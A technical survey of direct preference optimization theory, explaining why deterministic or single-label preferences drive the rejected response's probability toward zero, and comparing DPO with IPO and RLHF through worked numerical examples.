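# Deterministic preference labels and the collapse of rejected-response probability in DPO

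## Direct preference optimization and what a deterministic label is

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label that identifies the preferred one. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, and a coefficient, β, sets how strongly the method keeps the model near its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high reward. DPO replaces both steps with one loss function that can be minimized by ordinary gradient descent on a fixed dataset.

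*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) points out a weakness in DPO. If one response is certain to win the comparison, the model that minimizes the DPO loss gives the other response probability zero, whatever the value of β. But real training runs stop well before any such minimum, and the gradient shrinks as training proceeds. Whether the rejected response loses all its probability in practice depends on how close training gets to the minimum, and on what "certain" means for a dataset with one label per pair.

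### Policies and KL divergence

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*). The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to each prompt. Researchers call this distribution a policy and write it as π. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from the start of DPO training, usually after supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

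Whole responses have tiny probabilities even under a fluent model. If each token of a 500-token response has probability 0.5, the response has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. Papers therefore use natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, and the log-probability of this response is about −347 nats. Since tiny probabilities are normal, the relevant measure for a rejected response is how far its probability has fallen from its value under π_ref.

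The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy as a whole has moved. For a given prompt, which the formulas below leave out, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where the sum runs over all responses y. Suppose that only two responses exist, A and B, and that the reference policy gives each of them 0.5. A policy with 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B has a divergence of 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. With 0.99 on A and 0.01 on B the divergence is 0.637. With everything on A it is log 2, or 0.693.

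The KL penalty for removing B altogether is therefore finite, and only slightly larger than the penalty for cutting B's probability to 1%. But as B's probability approaches zero, the rate at which the divergence increases has no upper bound, so any finite advantage for A still leaves B with some probability.

### From a reward to the DPO loss

RLHF assumes a reward r(y), a number that scores each response, and looks for the policy that maximizes

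E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over responses drawn from π. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference. The problem has an exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues obtain it by rewriting the objective, up to a constant, as a KL divergence between π and one particular distribution, which they then call optimal because a KL divergence reaches its lowest value, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. That distribution is

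π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the two-response example, let A have a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. The optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.27 at β = 1, 0.12 at β = 0.5 and about 0.000045 at β = 0.1. A smaller β makes the policy more extreme, but B keeps a positive probability as long as the rewards are finite.

Nobody observes these rewards directly. What a developer has is comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model connects the two. It assumes that the probability of preferring response y₁ to response y₂ is

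p(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any finite number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a preference of 0.5, a reward gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99, but no finite gap gives exactly 1.

DPO combines the two formulas. Taking the logarithm of the exact solution and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [π_r(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

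Z is impractical to compute, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Let y_w be the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. Then

p(y_w ≻ y_l) = σ( β log [π_r(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log [π_r(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)] ).

This is a statistical model of the labels with no reward in it. The remaining step is to put the policy in training, π, in the place of π_r and to fit it by maximum likelihood. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded label, averaged over the dataset:

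L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log [π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)] ).

The loss no longer has a separate KL penalty. β and π_ref appear only inside the sigmoid, and no part of the loss measures the policy's overall distance from the reference. The penalty still has its intended effect at the optimum if the derivation's assumptions hold, including the assumption that rewards are finite.

### Margin, scaled margin and implicit reward

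For a single pair, the loss depends on the policy through one number. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, uses it as the main variable and calls it the margin:

Δ = log [π(y_w) / π(y_l)] − log [π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l)].

The loss for the pair is −log σ(u), where u = βΔ is the margin scaled by β. At the start of training the two policies are the same, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

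Rafailov and colleagues call β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] the implicit reward of a response. The scaled margin u is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry model with these rewards, σ(u) is the probability that the chosen response is preferred.

At a margin of Δ, the ratio of rejected to chosen probability is e^(−Δ) times its value under the reference policy. Since Δ = u/β, the same loss value can correspond to very different policies, depending on β. The table gives e^(−Δ) for the two values of β used in the original DPO experiments, 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

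| Preference σ(u) | Scaled margin u | Loss | Factor at β = 0.1 | Factor at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.73 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.105 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.012 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.010 | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 1 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Even a factor of 10⁻²⁰ can be a small change per token. It corresponds to a margin of 46 nats, which over a response of 500 tokens is 0.09 nats per token. If the whole change comes from the rejected response, the probability of each token drops by about 9%. The same margin can also come from a rise in the chosen response's probability, or from a fall in both probabilities in which the rejected one falls further. An infinite margin, however, requires π(y_l) to be zero, because π(y_w) cannot exceed 1.

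Papers on DPO use different notation. Here β is always the KL coefficient, which Azar and colleagues write as τ. Kruzhilov uses τ for a stopping tolerance, the gradient size below which updates no longer matter in practice, which is written s here. In an appendix by Rafailov and colleagues, τ is a ranking of several responses, and u has the opposite sign from the u used here. Kruzhilov also defines β differently, as the KL coefficient divided by the scale of the noise in the annotators' choices. The two definitions of β agree in the usual formulation, which sets the noise scale to 1.

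### Where the labels come from

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent use of the standard method on a family of Japanese language models. For each prompt, the developers drew four responses from the fine-tuned model. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, scored each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness or from 1 to 5 for safety. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. For helpfulness, the developers kept a pair only if the top score was above 6 and the two scores were at least 2 points apart. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller of the two models. Training used β = 0.5, with log-probabilities summed over the whole response, and made two passes over the data in batches of 256 pairs, or about 1,200 updates.

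In this training, a pair of responses scored 9 and 3 gets the same label as a pair scored 7 and 5, because the loss uses only the order of the two responses and not the size of the difference.

Values of β from different projects are not directly comparable. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) trained their 70-billion-parameter model on a fixed dataset with β = 25 and a loss that normalizes log-probabilities by length. If both responses have 500 tokens, a β of 25 on per-token averages is equivalent to a β of 0.05 on sums. They followed this with online DPO at β = 0.1, in which the current policy generates new responses for each batch of prompts and a judge model picks the best and the worst. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports a similar online stage, in which a reward model ranks two sampled responses. Online training changes the problem somewhat because the policy does not train repeatedly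 on the same fixed pairs.

Some datasets label each response by which model wrote it, without comparing the two texts. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the DPO data for OLMo 3, another openly documented model, includes 125,000 such pairs. The chosen response comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected response from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

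### Three meanings of "deterministic"

Azar and colleagues define the true preference as a probability over human raters. A true preference of 0.8 means that a rater picked at random has an 80% chance of choosing y_w. "Deterministic" can refer either to this probability or to the labels a developer has.

**Deterministic preference.** The true probability that a rater prefers y_w is exactly 1, so every rater would choose it, however many the developer asked. The Bradley–Terry model can represent this only with an infinite reward gap. This is the case in which the zero-probability result holds exactly.

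**Near-deterministic preference.** The true preference is close to 1, for example 0.99. With enough labels for the pair, about one in a hundred will favour y_l, so the average loss is lowest at a finite u, where σ(u) = 0.99. At that point, the ratio of rejected to chosen probability is 10⁻²⁰ times its reference value at β = 0.1, and 10⁻⁴ times at β = 0.5 (see the table). The ratio stays above zero, and β still controls it.

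A **unanimous label** means that all the labels recorded for the pair agree, so the empirical preference (the observed share of wins) is 1. This describes the dataset and gives little information about the raters. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 0.8 that appears to be 1 because there are only a few labels. At that preference, three independent raters would all choose y_w with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. A pair with a single label is always unanimous, but at a true preference of 0.8, that label will mark the less popular response as the winner one time in five.

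The fixed pairs used to train LLM-jp-4, Apertus 1.5 and OLMo 3 all have unanimous labels in this sense. Whether the preferences are also deterministic depends on whose preference the label represents. The OLMo 3 rule would label a pair the same way every time, so a preference probability of 1 describes the rule correctly. That probability is probably too high for human raters on at least some pairs, since a small model will sometimes write the better answer.

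If a pair occurs in the data only with y_w as the winner, it contributes −log σ(u) to the DPO loss, whether the true probability that y_w is preferred is 1, 0.99 or 0.8.

### The open question

For such a pair, −log σ(u) decreases toward zero as u grows but never reaches it. The loss for that pair alone is therefore lowest at an infinite margin, where the rejected response has probability zero. The gradient also shrinks toward zero as u grows, so training slows down, and every actual run ends after a finite number of updates. The LLM-jp-4 run, for example, went through its pairs twice.

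To understand the rejected probability at the end of training, we therefore need to know how large the margin is at that point, how much its size depends on β, the learning rate and the number of updates, and how much of it comes from a fall in π(y_l) rather than a change in π(y_w).

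## Theory of the exact optimum: why certain preferences cancel the KL penalty

If a pair's label never varies, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β. Azar and colleagues explain this with a more general objective, ΨPO, which keeps the KL penalty as a separate term and so shows what the penalty has to outweigh.

### The ΨPO objective

Let p(y ≻ y′) be the true probability that a rater prefers y to y′. The ΨPO objective is to find the policy that maximizes

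E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy π, and y′ comes from μ, the distribution that produced the responses for comparison. Ψ is a non-decreasing function that converts a probability of winning into a score. A policy therefore scores well if its responses tend to beat those from μ, and it pays a penalty for its distance from the reference.

This objective contains no reward. The link to rewards comes from one choice of Ψ, the log-odds:

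Ψ(q) = log [q / (1 − q)].

Here Ψ is the log-odds function, the inverse of the sigmoid. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, p(y ≻ y′) is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), so Ψ turns it back into r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus the average reward under μ. That average is the same for every y, so it doesn't affect which policy is best, and the objective becomes the RLHF objective, E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref). Rafailov and colleagues had shown that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy under the Bradley–Terry model. The Ψ, RLHF and DPO objectives therefore all have the same optimum, which is Proposition 1 of Azar and colleagues. The proposition assumes that every response has a real-valued, and therefore finite, reward.

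The solution has the same form as the RLHF solution, with an average score in place of the reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/β) / Z, where g(y) is the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over y′ from μ.

### The optimum for two responses

Suppose that only two responses exist, A and B, and that raters prefer A with probability p. A response compared with itself has a preference of 0.5, whose log-odds are zero. If μ produces A with probability m, then g(A) is (1 − m) log [p/(1 − p)] and g(B) is −m log [p/(1 − p)]. The difference is log [p/(1 − p)] for any m, so the sampling distribution drops out and

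π*(B) / π*(A) = [π_ref(B) / π_ref(A)] × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β).

The optimal odds of the rejected response are its reference odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on p and β. The table gives this factor.

| Preference p | Log-odds | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.010 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 1 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
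| 1 | infinite | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Azar and colleagues derive the zero-probability result in the last row by noting that a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite reward gap in the Bradley–Terry model, then substituting that gap into the closed-form solution.

In the other rows, the factor approaches 1 as β increases, so a large enough β brings the policy as close to the reference as one likes. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any finite set of responses under the Bradley–Terry model. If all preferences lie strictly between 0 and 1, the rewards are finite and share a common bound, so exp(r(y)/β) tends to 1 for every response as β grows, and the policy approaches π_ref. As β falls to zero, the policy instead puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. When each prompt has one pair with one label, the recorded preference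 is 1, and the paper shows that, for any β, the minimizers of the DPO loss do not depend on π_ref.

A moderate β can offset a strong preference, because the required β grows with the logarithm of the odds. To keep the factor at one half, β must equal log [p/(1 − p)] divided by log 2. That is 2 for a preference of 0.8, 6.6 for 0.99 and about 10 for 0.999. If one rater in a million prefers B, it is about 20. The required β becomes infinite only when the preference is exactly 1.

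These values of β are still far above the 0.1 and 0.5 used in the original DPO experiments. At β = 0.1 and a preference of 0.99, the factor is hard to distinguish from zero in a choice between two short answers. The exact result at p = 1 is therefore the limit of a trend that is already strong at ordinary settings.

### Why no penalty is large enough

Consider moving a small amount of probability from B to A. Per unit moved, the expected score rises by log [p/(1 − p)]. The KL divergence changes by log [π(A)/π_ref(A)] − log [π(B)/π_ref(B)], which is the margin Δ, so the penalty rises by βΔ. At the optimum the two are equal:

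Δ = log [p/(1 − p)] / β.

A finite margin can balance any finite gain per unit, but at p = 1 the gain is infinite, so no finite margin is enough.

By contrast, the total penalty for removing B stays finite. A policy that removes B and rescales the remaining probabilities has a KL divergence from the reference of −log(1 − π_ref(B)). If the two responses each have a reference probability of 0.5, the penalty is only 693 even at β = 1,000. The penalty is much smaller for a full-length response from a language model. Removing a response with a reference probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹ adds about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹ nats to the divergence.

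The infinite gain comes from the log-odds function, which has no upper bound. Raising a preference from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the score, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. Going from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds another 2.3. Azar and colleagues consider this undesirable even before the preference reaches 1, because such an objective gives as much weight to tiny improvements near certainty as to large ones near an even split.

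Replacing the KL divergence with a related measure does not solve the problem. f-DPO generalizes DPO to other divergences by replacing the logarithm in the loss with a different increasing function. Hu and colleagues show that for any valid choice, this function still tends to minus infinity as π(y_l) approaches zero. The loss for a pair with a fixed label therefore reaches its lowest value as it does under KL, regardless of the reference policy.

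### What "optimum" means at a preference of 1

The argument at p = 1 uses several formulas outside the range where they hold. Azar and colleagues define Ψ as a function from the interval [0, 1] to the real numbers, but the log-odds function has no real value at 0 or 1. For a policy that uses both responses, the expected score contains π(A)μ(B) times plus infinity and π(B)μ(A) times minus infinity. This sum is undefined, so the objective cannot rank any two such policies or assign a value to π_ref. Proposition 1 also does not apply, because no finite rewards produce a preference of 1.

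The DPO loss has a definite value at every finite margin. Its infimum (greatest lower bound) is zero, but no policy that gives both responses positive probability reaches it. Language models normally compute token probabilities with a softmax, which gives every token a positive probability, apart from numerical rounding, so the loss has no minimizer among these policies.

One way around this is to define the loss as zero for a policy with π(B) = 0. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) use a convention of this kind in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. They prove that the predictor with the lowest expected logistic loss equals the log-odds of the true preference, which they set to plus infinity when the preference is 1. For their later results on when preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, they assume that preferences lie strictly between 0 and 1.

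The zero-probability result holds in the limit, which can be taken in two ways. The first is to solve the problem for p below 1 and then let p approach 1, which sends the factor in the table to zero at any fixed β. The second is to set p = 1 and consider any sequence of policies whose loss approaches zero. Their margins must grow without bound, which forces π(B) to zero.

The order of the limits matters, though, because the factor goes to 0 as p approaches 1 with β fixed, but goes to 1 as β goes to infinity with p fixed. "Whatever the value of β" therefore means for each fixed β.

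### When a minimizer exists

Azar and colleagues also prove a more general equivalence, Proposition 4, for preferences that need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. If some reward function minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, which RLHF uses to fit its reward model, then DPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF with that reward. The proof is a change of variables. Each reward function r has a corresponding policy π_r, and the Bradley–Terry loss of r equals the DPO loss of π_r, so r minimizes the first loss exactly when π_r minimizes the second.

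This result assumes that a minimizing reward function exists. The stated purpose of the assumption is to exclude cases where the loss is lowest when some rewards go to plus or minus infinity, as happens when one of two responses is preferred with probability 1.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, go further and give an existence result of their own. Their Proposition 27 states that the DPO problem has exactly one solution if every response has a positive probability under μ. Let θ(y) be the implicit reward of y at the solution. The condition for an optimum is then that, for every response y,

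Σ μ(y′) p(y ≻ y′) = Σ μ(y′) σ(θ(y) − θ(y′)),

where both sums run over all responses y′. The left side is the average rate at which y wins against responses from μ, and the right side is the same rate according to the fitted model.

As stated, the proposition allows preferences of exactly 0 or 1, but the proof does not establish that a minimizer exists in those cases. It shows that the loss is strictly convex, up to a constant added to all the rewards. Strict convexity implies that there is at most one minimizer, but not that one exists. For example, the DPO loss for a single pair, log(1 + e^(−u)), is strictly convex and has no minimum. With two responses and p = 1, the optimality condition would require σ(θ(A) − θ(B)) to equal 1, which no finite rewards can achieve.

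The missing step is easy to supply if all preference probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. Each response in a pair then wins some comparisons, so the expected loss goes to infinity as the reward gap goes to infinity in either direction. The loss therefore has a minimum at finite gaps, and strict convexity makes it unique.

### More than two responses

A deterministic preference between two responses does not always produce an infinite reward gap when the data also include comparisons with other responses. Suppose that raters always prefer A to B, but that A and B each win half of their comparisons with a third response, C. A very large gap between A and B would require a large gap between C and at least one of them, which would fit those even results badly. If μ produces the three responses equally often, the condition above puts A's implicit reward 1.51 above B's. The fitted model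 then predicts that A beats B with probability 0.82, although the true probability is 1.

In this example β has its usual effect. The factor for B relative to A is e^(−1.51/β), which is 3 × 10⁻⁷ at β = 0.1, 0.22 at β = 1 and 0.86 at β = 10. The gap depends on how often C appears. If C makes up 1% of the responses from μ, and A and B share the rest equally, the gap rises from 1.51 to about 4.8. Chen and colleagues prove that the DPO solution depends on the sampling distribution in this way whenever the preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model.

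In general, the loss has no minimizer when the responses divide into two groups and every response in one group is certain to beat every response in the other. Raising all the rewards in the winning group by the same amount then lowers the loss without affecting comparisons within either group, and the rewards can grow without limit. If no such division exists, the rewards stay finite. For example, A may be certain to beat B, B certain to beat C, and C certain to beat A. With equal sampling, each response wins half its comparisons on average, so the best fit gives all three the same implicit reward. The DPO optimum is then the reference policy at every β, even though all three preferences are certain.

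The LLM-jp-4 data contain only one pair of responses for each prompt, so the two-response analysis applies to each prompt separately.

### IPO: a bounded alternative

Since the problem comes from an unbounded Ψ, Azar and colleagues propose a bounded one. The simplest choice is the identity, Ψ(q) = q, which gives identity preference optimization (IPO). A response's score is then its average probability of beating a response from μ, which cannot exceed 1. IPO also does not need the Bradley–Terry model.

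For two responses with μ equal to 0.5 each and a preference of 1, A has a score of 0.75 and B has a score of 0.25. The difference is 0.5, so the optimal margin is 0.5/β. If the reference policy is also uniform, then

π*(A) = σ(0.5/β) and π*(B) = σ(−0.5/β).

The probability of B is 0.0067 at β = 0.1, 0.38 at β = 1, and 0.49 at β = 10. A strong penalty keeps the policy near the reference even though the preference is certain.

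To train on labelled pairs, IPO needs a loss that does not require the average scores, which nobody observes directly. The derivation starts from the optimal policy, under which every pair of responses y and y′ satisfies

h(y, y′) = [g(y) − g(y′)] / β.

Here h(y, y′) is the margin of y over y′, and g is the average probability of winning. One could minimize the average squared difference between the two sides over pairs from μ. Azar and colleagues show that this average differs only by a constant from the average of (h(y, y′) − I/β)², where I is 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 if the rater preferred y′. A single label can replace the difference in g because y and y′ are independent draws from the same distribution and h is a term for y minus a term for y′.

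Each labelled pair appears in this average twice, once in each order. With the chosen response first, I is 1 and the term is (Δ − 1/β)². With the rejected response first, I is 0 and the term is Δ². The average of the two terms is

½ [(Δ − 1/β)² + Δ²] = (Δ − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²).

The last term is a constant, so the IPO loss for a pair is (Δ − 1/(2β))². This is smallest when the margin Δ is 1/(2β), and it increases if the margin grows beyond that. At β = 0.1 the target margin is 5 nats, which multiplies the odds of the rejected response by 0.0067.

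If a pair has many labels and a share p of them favours A, the average IPO loss is lowest at a margin of Δ = (p − 0.5)/β. The average DPO loss is lowest at Δ = log [p/(1 − p)]/β. The table compares these two margins, each multiplied by β.

| Preference p | DPO: βΔ | IPO: βΔ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.50 |

For preferences close to 0.5, DPO's margin is about four times IPO's at the same β, so the same β regularizes the two methods with different strength. IPO with a quarter of DPO's β would match DPO on these weak preferences, but its margin at p = 1 would still be finite, equal to 2 divided by DPO's β.

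Hu and colleagues confirm that IPO converges to the reference policy as β grows, whatever the preferences are, because its implicit reward is a probability and so stays between 0 and 1.

A policy that reaches a finite target can still give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO adds a constant margin to the reference policy's log-ratio. If the reference favours the rejected response by 8 nats and the target margin is 5, the policy still favours the rejected response by 3 nats when the IPO loss is zero.

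IPO also controls less than its original objective. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes, the loss restricts the ratio of the two responses' probabilities but not how far each moves from its reference value. Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, a uniform reference policy, and comparisons between only the first two. Any policy with the right ratio between those two minimizes the loss. At β = 1 and a preference of 1, the probabilities (0.62, 0.38, 0) and (0.062, 0.038, 0.9) both do. Their proof that IPO has a unique optimum therefore assumes that μ can produce every response the reference policy can.

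The consequences are worse if the reference policy almost never produces the response outside the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that a policy can minimize the expected IPO loss and still have an unbounded KL divergence from π_ref, because the loss places no limit on the probability of such a response. DPO has the same problem because its loss also depends only on ratios within pairs. IPO prevents a deterministic preference from driving the rejected response's probability to zero relative to the chosen one's, but its loss does not enforce the full KL penalty.

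### Why RLHF may avoid the problem

RLHF with an unrestricted reward model has the same problem in principle. If one response always wins, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy then gives the other response zero probability. According to Azar and colleagues, this does not happen in practice because the reward model is underfitted. Its training ends at finite rewards, partly because developers regularize it, and the reinforcement learning stage then weighs those finite rewards against the KL penalty.

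Suppose the reward model stops at a gap of 3 between the chosen and rejected responses, a predicted preference of 0.95. The optimal policy for this reward multiplies the reference policy's odds of the rejected response against the chosen one by e^(−3/β), which is 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ at β = 0.1, 0.05 at β = 1 and 0.74 at β = 10. Even if the true preference is exactly 1, the policy depends only on the fitted gap, so β still controls how far it moves from the reference policy. DPO has no separate reward model, and Azar and colleagues argue that it loses this protection.

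The comparison is somewhat uneven because it sets a reward model that stopped short of its optimum against a DPO policy that reached its own. A DPO run that stops at a scaled margin of 3 has an implicit reward gap equal to that of the underfitted reward model, and the same factor of e^(−3/β) for the rejected response. Azar and colleagues accept that stopping training early can limit overfitting in DPO. Their experiments compare DPO only with IPO, so they do not test the explanation for RLHF.

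The two methods still differ in practice. In RLHF, a developer can fix the reward model and then vary β, and the reward gap will stay at 3. In DPO, β is part of the loss that trains the policy, so changing it also changes the gradients, and the scaled margin after a given number of updates may no longer be 3.

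## Theory of finite datasets: when one label per pair counts as certainty

A DPO training run works from recorded labels and never from the true preference probability. Suppose that a developer collects several labels for two responses, A and B, and that a of them favour A and b favour B. The pair then contributes

−a log σ(u) − b log σ(−u)

to the loss, where u is the scaled margin of A over B. If both counts are positive, this is lowest at u = log(a/b). Four labels for A and one for B give a margin of log 4, or 1.39, which is also the right value for a true preference of 0.8. If b is zero, the best margin is infinite, whether A has one label or a thousand.

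Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, model the number of labels favouring A as binomial, with each of k labels independently favouring A with probability p. They then replace this count with its expected value, kp, and analyse the resulting loss. With few labels, the replacement greatly changes the optimum. For k = 1 and p = 0.8, the expected counts of 0.8 and 0.2 give a best scaled margin of 1.39, whereas the actual counts are either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, which give plus or minus infinity.

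### How often labels agree by chance

All k labels agree with probability p^k + (1 − p)^k, because they can all favour A or all favour B.

| True preference p | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.006 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

When the true preference is 0.8 and each pair gets five labels, about a third of the pairs will still have unanimous labels. Reducing that share below 5% takes 14 labels per pair, or 299 if the true preference is 0.99.

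Extra labels are much better at correcting the direction of a preference. At a true preference of 0.8, a single label favours the less popular response 20% of the time. When three labels all agree, they favour it only 1.5% of the time, and when five agree, 0.1%. A few labels per pair are therefore enough to identify the more popular response, but not to show that anyone disagrees.

Most developers do not collect even a few labels per pair. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) expect practical datasets to have one label per pair, or at most a handful. The LLM-jp-4 data, a current example, have one. The LLM-jp-4 developers required a minimum score gap, which probably removed many pairs with a true preference near 0.5, but single labels cannot show how strong the remaining preferences are.

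The binomial calculation also assumes independent raters. LLM-jp-4 used one judge model, and a judge that gives the same scores every time would produce unanimous labels for any k. More labels from such a judge would add no information about how much people disagree.

### When the optimum is finite

With three or more responses to a prompt, the labels can conflict even if each pair has only one label. Lester Ford's *Solution of a Ranking Problem from Binary Comparisons* (1957) gives the condition under which Bradley–Terry estimates are finite and unique, apart from a constant added to all of them. However one divides the responses into two groups, each group must contain a response that has beaten one in the other group. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every response to every other.

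The condition also applies to DPO if the policy has one free parameter per response, so that training can adjust each response's probability separately. The implicit rewards are then ordinary Bradley–Terry scores.

Suppose the labels put three responses in a total order, with a beating b, b beating c, and a beating c, once each. No chain of wins leads from c back to a or b, so the condition fails. The loss falls toward zero as the gaps between a and b and between b and c both grow. With a uniform reference policy, β = 1 and both gaps equal to 5, the probabilities are 0.993 for a, 0.0067 for b and 0.000045 for c. As the gaps grow further, the probabilities of b and c both go to zero.

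Fisch and colleagues use a chain of this kind and point out that DPO drives the score of c, the response that never wins, to minus infinity. The middle response also loses all its probability. It won one of its two comparisons, but that win over c only makes c fall faster.

If we reverse one label so that c beats a, the three wins form a cycle and Ford's condition holds. The optimum is then the reference policy for every β, as it was for a cycle of truly certain preferences.

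If Ford's condition fails, some margins can still be finite. The margin for a recorded win stays finite exactly when that win is part of a cycle of wins. Two opposite labels on the same pair count as a cycle. The table applies this rule to three responses, A, B and C.

| Recorded wins | Best fit to the labels |
|---|---|
| A over B once | B goes to zero; any probability for C |
| A over B three times, B over A once | Margin of A over B is (log 3)/β; any probability for C |
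| A over B, B over A, A over C | A and B keep their reference odds; C goes to zero |
| A over B, B over C | B and C go to zero |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | Reference policy |

Forming more pairs from the same scores does not produce a finite optimum. If the LLM-jp-4 developers had used all six pairs of their four scored responses, instead of only the best and the worst, the labels would still have followed the scores and so could not have formed a cycle. Without ties, three of the four responses, instead of one, would go to zero probability at the optimum. A finite optimum requires conflicting labels, for example from raters who disagree.

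### Where the probability goes

Fisch and colleagues prove the zero-probability result for a whole dataset, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. They omit prompts, but the argument is the same when each pair has its own prompt.

The pairs share no responses, so training can choose each pair's margin independently. The total loss therefore approaches its lower bound of zero only if every margin grows to infinity. This result, Proposition 1 in the paper, holds for any positive β. According to the paper, β can slow this growth but cannot change the limit.

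Corollary 1 describes the policies at that limit. If all reference probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, a policy is a global minimizer exactly when it assigns zero probability to every rejected response and positive probability to every chosen one. "Minimizer" here includes policies that assign zero probability to some responses.

The corollary puts almost no restriction on the probabilities of chosen responses. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.01 each, and the only label favours A. One policy gives A 0.9 and B 9 × 10⁻²¹, while another gives A 10⁻⁶ and B 10⁻²⁶. Both have odds of 10²⁰ for A over B, so both have a loss of 0.010 at β = 0.1. Under the second policy, nearly all the probability is on responses outside the dataset, and the preferred response is 10,000 times less likely than before training.

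The part about chosen responses depends on the assumption that no response appears twice. In the total order above, b is chosen in one pair and rejected in another, and its probability goes to zero. No policy satisfies the corollary's condition there, because it would have to give b both zero and positive probability. The loss can still get arbitrarily close to zero, provided that the probability of c falls faster than that of b.

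*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) explains the same freedom with linear algebra. It represents the dataset as a matrix with one row per label and one column for every possible combination of prompt and response. Each row has +1 in the column of the chosen response, −1 in the column of the rejected one, and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying this matrix by the vector of values log π − log π_ref gives all the margins, so DPO is logistic regression on the matrix.

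The matrix has far more columns than rows. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt has 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 500 tokens, and a typical dataset labels two of them. The matrix is therefore rank-deficient, so many different changes to the log-probabilities produce the same margins.

Their Proposition 1 states that the loss has infinitely many minimizers that put probability on unseen responses if two conditions hold. Every prompt must have at least one unseen response, and it must be possible to change the log-probabilities of only the responses in the dataset without changing any margin. The proof uses such a change to lower the probabilities of responses in the dataset and moves the lost probability to unseen responses.

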